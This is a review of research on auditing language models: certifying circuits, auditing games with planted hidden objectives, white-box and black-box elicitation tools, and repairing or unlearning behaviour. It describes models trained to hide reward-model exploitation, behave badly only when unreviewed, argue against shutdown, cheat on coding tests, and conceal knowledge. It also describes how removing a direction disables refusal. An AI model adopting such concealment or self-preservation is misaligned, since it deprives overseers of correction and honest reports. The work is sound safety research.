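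The usual approach is to test every candidate on one batch of prompts and report a circuit if any candidate scores above the threshold. The researchers tried this on six models the size of GPT-2 small, using claims that were false by half a percentage point. The usual approach accepted these claims 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. Their certificate accepted none of the false claims in 3,600 audits. An error of half a point may not matter much in practice, but the usual approach does not limit the chance of making one.

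Each certificate has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so several in a collection of 220 could be false. The researchers checked every certified set on a separate sample. All of them exceeded their thresholds, but five did so by too little to rule out chance.

They also audited refusal, which earlier work had traced largely to a single direction. In the five models that refused most harmful requests, they certified with 120 to 200 live tests that removing some direction stops refusal on more than 90% of such requests. These models refused 65% to 91% of 572 harmful requests before the removal and at most 1.4% after it. Adding a direction made them refuse 94.5% to 99.8% of harmless requests.

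The live tests were few, but they were only a small part of the work. Each refusal audit also required between 2,760 and 4,680 replies to find promising directions, and another 1,200 to estimate how well they worked. The population had only 572 requests, so the researchers could run the model on all of them, and did so at the end. A certificate saves more work when the population is too large to test completely.

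The test for refusal is also weak. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if one of 23 stock phrases appeared in its first 12 tokens, so a harmless warning that used different wording could count as "not refused". Liu and colleagues got replies like this after removing neurons. The certificate for removing a direction therefore covers how replies begin, not whether they are harmful.

### One witness or every set

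He and colleagues could certify so many claims with so little computation because of the claims' logical form. "Some set of at most three heads is enough" is an existential claim, so one successful set, called a witness, proves it. The researchers never had to examine most of the other possible sets, even for claims that had about 10^26 of them.

To prove that no smaller set is enough, an auditor has to rule out every smaller set. Each one can be quick to rule out. If a pair of heads succeeded at least 90% of the time, two failures in a row would happen at most 1% of the time, so the auditor can reject a pair that fails its first two tests. But at this 90% threshold, ruling out every individual head in a model took 672 to 2,560 tests, and ruling out every pair took about 110,000 to 330,000.

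The numbers grow quickly in a model with 1,024 heads, such as the Llama-3 model from which Huang, Zhang and colleagues removed about 50 heads. The table assumes two tests per set and 100 tests per second.

| Heads in each set | Number of sets | Time to rule out all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 20 seconds |
| 2 | 523,776 | 3 hours |
| 3 | About 178 million | 41 days |
| 4 | About 46 billion | 29 years |

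There are about 3 × 10^85 sets of 50 heads, so testing them individually is impossible. An auditor would need a structural reason to rule out many sets at once, such as a proof that certain heads cannot affect the output.

Safety claims are usually universal. For example, an auditor who has deleted a backdoor circuit wants to know that no combination of the remaining components can still run the backdoor. Finding the first circuit showed only that one such combination existed. The certified result about refusal is also an existence claim. It establishes that removing one direction can switch off most refusals, but not that protecting this direction would keep the model safe, because removing a different one might work equally well.

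Directions cannot all be listed, because there are infinitely many. In two models, He and colleagues certified that no candidate direction could make the model refuse half of the harmless requests. The candidates were calculated from average activations at particular layers and token positions, and the certificate does not apply to other directions.

A safety claim usually has to hold for every prompt as well. For example, a single failure disproves the claim that a model never gives instructions for nerve gas. Testing thousands of random prompts without a failure can show that failures are rare among similar prompts, but not that there are none. Random sampling is a reasonable way to test claims that allow some failures, such as the claim that a direction controls refusal on more than 90% of requests.

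Statistical certificates also assume that future prompts will come from the same population as the tested ones, but an attacker doesn't choose prompts at random. If a safeguard works on 99.9% of harmful requests, the attacker will look for the other 0.1%, and can share a successful prompt with others. Sampling more prompts from the same population makes the estimate of the average more precise, but no more relevant to this attacker. Backdoors are an extreme case. If a trigger occurs in one prompt in a billion, an audit of 200 random prompts has about a one in five million chance of including it.

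## Searching for unsafe behaviour that nobody has named

Every method described so far needs a description of the behaviour. Patching requires prompts that elicit it, and a certificate requires a claim about it. Suppose fine-tuning has accidentally taught a model to favour one country's interests whenever it gives policy advice. Auditors who don't suspect this won't write the prompts that would reveal it, so they first need a lead, which is any sign of what the behaviour might be.

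### Where leads come from

An auditor who has an earlier version of the model can look for what has changed. Anthropic compares this approach, called model diffing, to the "diff" tools that let programmers review only the 50 lines that changed in a million-line program. Fine-tuning can slightly alter every weight in a neural network, which leaves no short list of changes to review, so auditors often compare the average activation of each neuron or feature on the same prompts. OpenAI researchers did this in their study of emergent misalignment.

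Suppose that the prompts are general questions about trade policy, and that a neuron for Russia has an average activation of 0.1 in the base model and 0.7 in the fine-tuned one. The increase is odd because none of the questions mentions Russia, so the auditor can ask the model about Russia next. But a neuron that fires at the start of bulleted lists may have risen by 2.0 because fine-tuning taught the model to write more lists. Ranking neurons by the size of the change would put the list neuron first. Dupre la Tour and Mossing similarly found that the largest changes in features were a poorer guide to misbehaviour than the features' estimated effects on the output.

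The comparison also misses anything the two versions share. If the model learned to favour Russia during pretraining, the neuron will average 0.7 in both versions, so the change will be zero.

Without an earlier version of the model, the auditor can scan the neurons or features that are active on ordinary prompts and flag any with a suspicious description. This produces many false leads. In a model with 350,000 neurons, a filter that flags one in a thousand leaves 350 to investigate. To give auditors less to read, researchers have trained models that translate a whole activation pattern into a few sentences. They have also built AI agents that question the model, inspect it with tools, and revise their guesses as they go.

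If questions about Russia produce slanted answers, the auditor has prompts that elicit the behaviour and can start patching. If they don't, the auditor has lost time and still doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

### Auditing games

When auditors find nothing, the model may be harmless or their tools may be poor. Auditing games, like the one Olah's team played with image classifiers, remove this ambiguity. One group plants a behaviour in the model, so auditors who find nothing have failed. Researchers can then count how often auditors succeed, and compare tools by giving different ones to different auditors.

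For Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked teams who did not know the objective to investigate the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the training. The model was first trained on synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 preferences supposedly found in all reward models, the programs that score a model's replies during training. Some preferences were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, but others could cause harm, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and hide that it was doing so.

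To win, a team had to discover that the model was exploiting what it believed to be errors in its reward model. The chocolate was only a symptom of this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded.

This result is encouraging, but it comes from four attempts on one model. The teams could not play again because they knew the answer, so later researchers replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start each game with no memory of earlier ones.

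### The 56 models in AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues used agents to compare tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, all of which play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each version has one of 14 planted behaviours. Some, such as flattery, show up in most conversations, while others appear only in particular circumstances. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, another leans towards Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third hides messages about AI welfare in its output when it believes it is generating training data.

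The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

At this stage many of the models revealed the planted behaviour when asked, which would have made the game too easy. The researchers collected these answers, rewrote them to hide the behaviour, and trained the models on the rewritten answers. For half of the models they used a stronger method, KTO, which also penalises the original answers. They planted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways and used two kinds of secrecy training with each, which gives the 56 models.

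The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most runs it had one additional tool. The researchers ran it 16 times on each target with each of 13 sets of tools, or about 11,600 times in all. At the end of each run it listed ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. This scoring is generous, because an agent can succeed with nine wrong guesses, and in a real audit somebody would have to check all ten.

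Five of the tools were white-box:

- **Sparse autoencoder:** lists the features that are active in the target.
- **Logit lens:** turns activations from a middle layer into tokens, as if that layer were the last.
- **Activation oracle:** a separate model that answers questions about the target's activations.
- **Honesty steering:** adds a direction calculated from honest and dishonest replies.
- **Admission steering:** adds a direction calculated from reply openings that invite a confession.

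The black-box tools changed how the agent obtained text from the target. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the target's reply. With user sampling, the target writes the user's next message instead of its own. With text completion, the target continues text outside the chat format. Each also had a "scaffolded" version, in which an auxiliary model wrote many varied inputs and the agent received all the results. Another tool supplied transcripts from Petri, an automated tester that stages long conversations.

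### Success rates in AuditBench

The table shows how often the agent won across all 56 models with some of these tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
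| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

White-box tools helped only on models that had learned from documents and had the milder secrecy training. On these models, the agent won 40.2% of the time with chat alone and 46.9% on average with a white-box tool. Going from never finding one of the 14 behaviours to always finding it would produce about the same 6.7-point gain. Scaffolded text completion reached 86.6% on the same models.

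White-box tools changed the agent's success rate by less than one point on models trained on conversations with the milder secrecy training. With the stronger secrecy training, they lowered it by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on conversation-trained ones. The latter were the hardest class, and no tool of any kind, including black-box tools, raised the success rate on them by more than 2.1 points.

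These averages combine very different results for different behaviours. One document-trained model was sceptical about AI regulation, but only in discussions of specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. With the sparse autoencoder, it saw features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 runs. It succeeded in 14 with the activation oracle, though scaffolded prefilling and text completion each reached 15. For the model that favoured Anthropic researchers, no white-box tool helped. When that model had to write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

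The white-box tools may have failed there because of the prompts. The sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the oracle all used activations from 50 generic questions. If none of those questions came from an Anthropic researcher, the components behind the favouritism may not have activated.

Agents also failed to follow up good evidence. In a model that cheats on coding tests, a sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of programming contests, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Honesty steering often made models report faults they didn't have, and the agents pursued those instead. Agents given the plain version of text completion never used it in two thirds of the runs. The scaffolded version ran the completions for them, which explains much of its advantage. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve, so the low scores for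 white-box tools partly reflect the agents' weakness as auditors.

### Extracting a secret

*AuditBench* tests whether agents can identify a behaviour. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) covers the narrower task of extracting a fact that a model uses but denies knowing. One model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. Another follows an encoded instruction in its prompt. A third gives advice suited to a woman (or, in another version, a man) but claims not to know the user's gender. A smaller AI model then tried to guess the secret, with or without information from a tool.

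Sparse autoencoders can return hundreds of active features, so the researchers ranked them by

score = (average activation on the prompt) × log(1 / share of ordinary text on which the feature fires)

A feature with an average activation of 2.0 that fires on half of all text scores 2.0 × 0.69, or about 1.4. A feature with an activation of 1.0 that fires on one token in a thousand scores 6.9. The formula lowers the ranking of features for punctuation and grammar and raises the ranking of rare ones that might reveal the secret.

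On ordinary prompts, both this method and the logit lens improved the guesses in most settings. Their output from the original model, before the secret was trained in, barely helped, so the tools were detecting the secret rather than something obvious in the prompt.

When the prompts asked for the secret directly, black-box methods did better than white-box ones. Prefilling a reply with words like "My secret is:" and sampling the user's side of the conversation both succeeded more than 90% of the time when the secret was the encoded instruction or the user's gender. White-box methods gave a smaller improvement over plain questioning. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse to answer "What is your secret?" without using the secret, so its activations at that point may not contain it. No method worked well when the prompts asked directly for the secret word.

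In an earlier draft of the study, the white-box tools looked much better at finding the secret word because the training data contained no unrelated chat, which biased the model's activations towards the word. The researchers then mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat to prevent this. A detail in how designers train the target model can therefore make a tool look more effective in an auditing game than it is.

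In these experiments, "black-box" methods include writing the start of the model's reply and making the model produce the user's next message. An outside auditor with an ordinary chat window can do neither. The best black-box results therefore depend on more access than the public has, though less than white-box tools require.

### Translating activations into text

The strongest result for a white-box tool comes from a return to the 2025 game. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a natural language autoencoder, which has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation pattern and writes a description of it. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to reproduce the original numbers. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstructor succeeds. The researchers measure success as

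share explained = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gives an error of 1.0 and the reconstruction gives an error of 0.3, the share explained is 0.7. The autoencoders in the study reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This score does not require the descriptions to be readable or true. To keep them readable, the researchers first trained both parts on text summaries written by another model. Ensuring that they are true is harder, and the verbaliser's descriptions often include made-up details, such as quotations that appear nowhere in the text. The descriptions are more reliable about general themes than about names, and a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true.

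The researchers also tested whether a description can identify something that affects the output. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt indicating that even numbers would earn a reward. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the reward appeared in the descriptions. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations at one token. Odd answers became much more common, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. However, the original behaviour changes with small details of the prompt.

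In the auditing game, an agent used an autoencoder trained on general text that did not include the documents used to plant the objective. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the descriptions of the activations, and found phrases about known reward model biases. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that such agents identified the hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time without access to the model's training data, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. In earlier versions of the game, success had depended on finding documents in the training data that revealed the objective, but an auditor may not have that data or may find nothing in it.

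At a success rate of 13%, 20 independent runs would have about a 94% chance of producing at least one correct report, but the auditor would not know which reports were correct. Reports that agree with one another, or that lead to a prediction the auditor can test, would deserve more attention.

The source of the winning phrases is also uncertain. The verbaliser began as a copy of the target, which had been trained on the invented paper, so the phrases may have come partly from what the verbaliser already encoded about the paper instead of from the activation. This hardly matters to an auditor who only wants a lead, but it weakens any claim that a certain activation represents the hidden objective. The results also depended on the layer. An autoencoder trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint produced text that mentioned reward models, but one trained on a layer two thirds of the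 way through produced text that mentioned only individual quirks.

The target in this game was trained on documents that described its own flaw, as were the *AuditBench* models on which white-box tools helped. Such training may give a model a concept of the flaw, which a tool can then detect in its activations. A model that develops a flaw through trial and error may never form such a concept. This can't fully explain the tools' success, since white-box tools failed on the document-trained models with stronger secrecy training. But it is a reason to doubt that success in these games would carry over to flaws nobody planted.

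### Planted and natural behaviour

Sheshadri and colleagues raise this doubt themselves, citing evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes only a small and interpretable part of a model's activations.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested three of the tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. To collect examples automatically, their system, CHIVE, gives a model tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and samples 30 replies to each. An AI investigator picks out unexpected behaviour and edits the prompt to find out what causes it. In one case, Gemma-3-27B described the output of a short program incorrectly in 26 of 30 replies. The program's two parameters were named "max" and "min", although "max" did not set the maximum. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 replies.

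The researchers turned these experiments into a test. A second AI model, the predictor, saw the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer was "yes" if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if it had changed it by 15 or less. Some predictors could also query a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder up to five times.

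None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two models tested. This held for predictors from three companies, and it still held after an AI agent spent a night searching for better prompts and settings. A weak auditor is therefore a less plausible explanation here than in *AuditBench*.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tools do well in auditing games because a planted quirk shows up as something out of place. If a model's activations refer to gold when nobody has mentioned gold, the auditor has an obvious lead. In the programming example, though, the cause is already visible in the prompt, so a tool that reports "parameter names" and "range of values" gives the predictor no new information. The predictor needs to know how the two are connected, and the descriptions from the natural language autoencoder stated such a connection for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

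The test has limits that matter for circuit audits. Predictors could read activations but not patch them, because patching would have come close to running the experiment whose result they were supposed to predict. The results are therefore not evidence against patching, which does test causes. The test also covered only explanations of known behaviour, so it doesn't show whether a tool can find unknown behaviour. Every cause in the test could be revealed by editing the prompt, so the test may have left out the cases where looking inside the model helps most.

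One such case is a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for mentions of testing in descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations. Nobody can check these descriptions against what the model actually believes, so the researchers changed the conditions and checked whether the mentions changed too. Mentions were rarer in real use than in many tests, and tended to become rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic. This supports using the method to compare situations. But in a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, the method detected suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it, so a low rate of mentions is poor evidence that the model suspects nothing.

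Natural language autoencoders have also helped to explain a fault that arose naturally. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the user's supposed native language, and the researchers then found faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. Karvonen and colleagues object that another model could guess this cause, and those of the other published cases they examined, from a description of the behaviour alone. The tool may still save time by helping researchers choose among many guesses, but these cases do not show that it finds causes other methods would miss.

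### Testing how easily a model learns the behaviour

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a model to misbehave openly and measure how little training it needs, instead of reading its activations. A model that already misbehaves in some hidden context should learn to do so everywhere more easily than a model that has to learn the behaviour from scratch.

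To make the difference visible, they update only a small, randomly chosen fraction of the trainable parameters, and calculate

recovered share = (behaviour score after limited training) / (behaviour score after training all the parameters)

If limited training brings the score to 60 and full training brings it to 80, the recovered share is 0.75. The fraction of parameters trained has to be large enough that some models learn something, but small enough that not every model learns the behaviour.

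The researchers planted five behaviours in Qwen3-8B, including laziness and arguing against being shut down. Each appeared only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the replies. Ten black-box attacks, half of which used prefilling, could not distinguish these models from harmless controls. After 5% of the parameters were trained on 450 open examples of the behaviour, every model with a hidden behaviour showed it more strongly than its control.

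The method also worked on seven *AuditBench* models from the class where the other tools had failed, although these were smaller versions based on Qwen3-14B. The examples did not have to match the hidden behaviour exactly. For the model that was sceptical about AI regulation, the researchers used replies that dismissed safety checks and called for rapid deployment. But they had selected models that showed their behaviour clearly, and they knew which subject to train on, whereas the agents in *AuditBench* had to find the subject themselves.

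Kane and colleagues then studied behaviour that nobody had planted. An earlier search had found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it hasn't, but none that make it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters, the recovered share was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. Similarly, Gemma-3-27B, which can express distress in long conversations, needed a smaller fraction of its parameters than two other models to learn to express distress openly.

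These results are promising, but a behaviour can be easy to learn for other reasons. Safety training probably discourages anger and drug recommendations more strongly than false claims about code, so the first two might be harder to teach even if the model had a hidden tendency towards them. A better control would be a behaviour that the model is known to lack and that safety training discourages as strongly as the hidden one. The researchers have not established how often the method gives false alarms or misses a behaviour, and they have not compared it with other tools in a realistic audit.

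This method also requires the auditor to suspect a specific behaviour, because each test needs examples of it. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger, which is an advantage over SafeSeek's search for backdoors. But a positive result doesn't reveal the trigger or identify any components, so the auditor still has to find prompts that elicit the behaviour in the original model before tracing the circuit responsible.

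Hidden triggers are hardest to find when someone has deliberately concealed them. Cryptographers have proved that, under standard assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant some kinds of backdoor that no feasible test will detect.

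## Repairing a model at the components found

Once an audit has traced an unsafe behaviour to particular components, the developer can try to repair the model by changing only those. The table shows five ways to do this.

| Repair | What the developer does | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | Sets the component's contribution to zero or to an average | It needs no training and is easy to reverse |
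| Scale | Multiplies the component's output by a fixed number | It needs no training and can strengthen a restraint as well as weaken a source of harm |
| Retrain | Fine-tunes the component's weights and leaves the rest alone | It can change what the component does, with less risk to other abilities |
| Freeze | Keeps the component's weights fixed during later training | It protects a restraint while the model learns something else |
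| Spread | Trains more components to do the same job | An attacker has to get past more of them |

Removing a component that produces harm is the obvious repair. Both removing the backdoor circuit and fine-tuning only that circuit worked on most of SafeSeek's planted backdoors. But other components can compensate for the missing one (self-repair), and removal weakens the model's other abilities if the component also supports them. A developer who wants to strengthen refusal needs one of the other four methods.

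### Scaling the chain from detection to refusal

*From Detection to Refusal* describes refusal as a three-step process. Detection heads respond to the harmful word, safety neurons strengthen their signal, and refusal heads turn it into a refusal.

To find the detection heads, the researchers used pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "Explain how to make a bomb using everyday items" and the same sentence with "model" in place of "bomb". They measured each head's attention weight from the end of the prompt to that word. A head's score on a pair is the difference between the two weights, so a head with a weight of 0.30 on "bomb" and 0.05 on "model" scores 0.25. For the other two links, they calculated the average difference in the residual stream between the model's refusals and its helpful replies, then chose the heads and neurons that add the most in the direction of that difference.

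To test whether the detection heads influence the refusal heads, they patched only the detection heads' outputs from the harmless run into the harmful one. In five of the six models, this removed between 20% and 35% of the difference in the refusal heads' contribution between the two runs, and patching in the opposite direction restored between 39% and 71% of it. The detection heads therefore affect the refusal heads in these models, but at least 65% of the difference remained after the first patch, so the refusal heads must also get the signal from elsewhere. In the sixth model, Llama 3, the two shares were only 0.7% and 18%.

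The repair doubles the output of the top 3% of detection heads and of refusal heads. In some models it also multiplies the output of the top 1% of safety neurons by 1.5. The developer makes these changes in the weights, so the repaired model runs at its usual speed. The researchers attacked each model with GCG, which searches for a string of tokens that, when added to a harmful request, makes the model comply. They also tested the models on harmless prompts that look harmful.

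| Model | Safe replies under attack | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 77% → 98% | 38.8% → 45.3% |
| Llama 2 | 53% → 87% | 69.4% → 64.2% |
| Mistral | 36% → 62% | 31.6% → 48.3% |
| Guanaco | 10% → 18% | 19.7% → 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 30% → 70% | 18.8% → 28.0% |
| Qwen3 | 53% → 89% | 26.1% → 35.9% |

On average, safe replies rose from 43% to 71%, but refusals of harmless prompts also rose, from 34% to 41%. Some of the gain may therefore come from the models becoming more likely to refuse anything that looks suspicious. Scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by about two points on average, though Qwen2.5 lost almost eight points on one of them.

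The researchers optimised the attacks in the table against the repaired models, which is the fair test. The repair looked better against strings optimised for the original models. Mistral, for example, gave safe replies to 87% of those strings, compared with 62% of the strings optimised for its repaired version. Results against PAIR, an attack in which a second AI model keeps rewording the request, varied between models. Safe replies rose from 48% to 94% in Qwen3, but only from 4% to 20% in Qwen2.5.

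Scaling the components too strongly can make the model's replies unsafe. In Llama 3, doubling the output of the attention heads alone gave 99% safe replies under the GCG attack, but quadrupling it gave 8%. Later components had probably never received signals that strong.

The researchers compared removing these components with removing random ones, but they did not make the same comparison for scaling. This gap is serious because doubling Llama 3's detection heads alone raised safe replies from 72% to 97%, although those heads had almost no measured effect on its refusal heads. The repair therefore apparently worked for a reason other than the one the chain suggests.

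### Retraining only the circuit

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, used EAP-IG to find a circuit of MLP components for each of five kinds of harm. They then fine-tuned two copies of the model on harmful prompts, changing only the circuit's weights, which usually make up less than 5% of the model. One copy learned to refuse and the other learned to comply. The repair adds the difference between them to the original model:

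new weights = original weights + strength × (refusing copy − complying copy)

The subtraction should cancel anything that both copies learned, such as the style of the training prompts.

The researchers repaired six models for each kind of harm. The models refused between 1% and 65% of harmful prompts before the repair and between 24% and 94% afterwards. The share of harmless prompts they refused rose from about 1% to between 1% and 11%. A similar method that can change any weight was often less selective. For crime in Llama-3.2-3B, both methods made the model refuse about 80% of harmful prompts, but the unrestricted one also made it refuse 37% of harmless prompts, compared with 2% for the circuit repair. The researchers also tested general knowledge in two models. Scores fell by at most 0.9 points in Gemma-3-4B, but by 6.0 points in Llama-3.2-3B after the crime repair.

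The repairs also raised Gemma's refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a separate set of harmful requests, from 63% to between 66% and 86%, depending on the repair. However, they affected kinds of harm they did not target. The crime repair raised Gemma's refusals of requests for legal advice from 20% to 80%. The hate repair hardly changed its refusals of hateful requests, and lowered its refusals of requests about crime from 76% to 69%. Broad transfer is useful in a general defence, but it is evidence against the idea that each circuit controls one kind of harm.

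To test whether the location mattered, Kasliwal and colleagues also applied the repair to the components that EAP-IG had ranked lowest. Each cell in the table gives the share of harmful prompts refused, then the share of harmless prompts refused.

| Model and kind of harm | Original model | Highest-ranked components | Lowest-ranked components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, crime | 34.8% / 0.4% | 88.2% / 1.2% | 91.0% / 12.8% |
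| Gemma, hate | 64.6% / 0.4% | 86.4% / 1.0% | 89.2% / 1.6% |
| Gemma, health | 4.6% / 0.4% | 47.2% / 1.0% | 82.8% / 36.4% |
| Llama, crime | 25.4% / 0.6% | 80.4% / 1.8% | 91.2% / 23.8% |
| Llama, hate | 44.2% / 0.6% | 79.2% / 1.0% | 59.0% / 1.2% |
| Llama, sexual content | 1.6% / 0.6% | 52.0% / 6.2% | 12.8% / 1.0% |

The researchers conclude that the ranking found the parts of the model that matter. The Llama results for hate and sexual content support this, because the same repair achieved much less at the lowest-ranked components. In Gemma, though, repairing the lowest-ranked components also produced many refusals. It usually made the model refuse many harmless requests too, but for hate, repairing the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked components worked almost equally well. Even the refusals of harmless requests are hard to interpret, since a weaker edit to the lowest-ranked components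 might have caused fewer of them. The researchers also ran each experiment with only one random seed.

### Freezing a circuit or spreading its work

Freezing is useful when a developer wants to train a safe model further. Llama stayed safer when it was fine-tuned with SafeSeek's alignment circuit frozen than when it was fine-tuned conventionally. But freezing a component's weights does not freeze its inputs. If a developer froze only the refusal heads, later training could still weaken the detection heads, and the refusal heads would then receive a weaker signal. Freezing also offers no protection against someone who has the weights and wants to remove the restraint, because they can unfreeze the component.

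Spreading safety over more components is meant to make it harder to defeat. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned four models on the models' own replies to 256 harmful instructions. During this training, they switched off a random half of the heads at a time so that the models couldn't rely on just a few. They doubled the output of the remaining heads to keep the total output about the same. They also trained the models on harmless instructions with all the heads working, to preserve other abilities.

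Before this training, four kinds of jailbreak made Llama-3 give harmful replies between 74% and 100% of the time. Afterwards, none succeeded more than 1.3% of the time. Qwen-2 improved less, and one attack still succeeded 21% of the time. No model lost more than 2.5 points on any of seven tests of ability. Refusals of harmless prompts rose by two points in Llama-2 and fell slightly in the other three models.

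These results are better than those of either repair to a located circuit, though the attacks and models were different. The researchers compared the trained models with the originals, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training on refusals rather than from spreading refusal across more components.

### Whether the right location makes a better repair

Scaling, retraining or freezing a circuit makes sense only if the best place to change a behaviour is where the model produces it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, could state correctly.

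They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For example, given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the representation of "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. They then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring MLP layers and measured the share of the lost probability that came back, called the tracing effect.

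Next they edited the facts with ROME, a method that rewrites the weights of one MLP layer to make the model give a chosen false answer, such as that a university in Madrid is in Sweden. They repeated this at different layers and measured

edit success = (new probability of the false answer − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

The size of the tracing effect at a layer barely predicted whether an edit there would succeed. The correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, which ROME normally edits, and close to zero at most other layers. It would have been positive if the best layer to edit were the one that stores the fact. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

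ROME makes this test harder for causal tracing to pass. Its average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, as well as erasing or strengthening facts instead of replacing them. The tracing effect never explained more than about three additional percentage points of the variation. The researchers suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers add to the residual stream. If so, tracing could correctly identify where a fact is stored and still not help in choosing where to edit.

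Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, asked the reverse question of whether a successful edit shows that the location was right. They started from an existing method for making a model more truthful. It trains a simple classifier on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads and picks the 16 whose activations best separate true answers from false ones. It then adds the average difference between the true-answer and false-answer activations to those heads' outputs. This worked far better at the chosen heads than at 16 random ones, which by the usual standard is strong evidence that the chosen heads control truthfulness.

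However, the comparison was unfair because the method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to calculate the edit, so the edit is likely to be poor at any head where the classifier does badly. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. These edits worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model at the chosen heads, and often just as well at random heads. They also tried editing 24 heads one at a time. Five of them matched full fine-tuning, and none of those five had a high classifier score.

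A successful edit therefore shows that a component can control a behaviour, not that it normally does. In the loan office, an inspector could train almost any clerk to add a slip that gets Ann rejected, no matter who used to decide such cases. Comparing the edit with others made to random components helps only if the experimenter tunes every edit equally well.

Neither study shows that finding components is useless. Both tested edits that add or change information, whereas removing a component tests what it already contributes. They also studied facts and truthfulness in fairly small models, so their results might differ for refusal. Kasliwal and colleagues did get a better repair for two kinds of harm in Llama by editing the highest-ranked components.

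A repair can also fail when it targets the right location. A backup component may take over, or the behaviour may depend on many more components than the developer changed, as Shone and Dunlap found for facts. A failed repair is therefore weak evidence that the auditor blamed the wrong component. Developers need separate evidence that the location is right and that the repair works. If they only want a safer model, evidence that the repair works matters more.

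### Unlearning that hides knowledge

A repair can pass its test without removing what the developer wanted to remove. Unlearning, for example, is training meant to make a model forget dangerous material while keeping its other abilities. In a case study from November 2026, Shone and Dunlap concluded that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

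Shone and Dunlap studied 23 public models that developers had trained to forget cybersecurity knowledge useful for attacks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026). The models' scores had fallen towards chance on the standard test of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, which asks for a letter from A to D. The researchers instead compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still had the highest probability on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

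Examining the neurons revealed two ways of hiding an answer. In the models that did best on the standard test, some neurons had become 20 to 100 times more active on text about cybersecurity, which added noise that disrupted the answer. This resembles a backdoor triggered by such text. Other models seemed to compute the answer in their middle layers and suppress it near the end.

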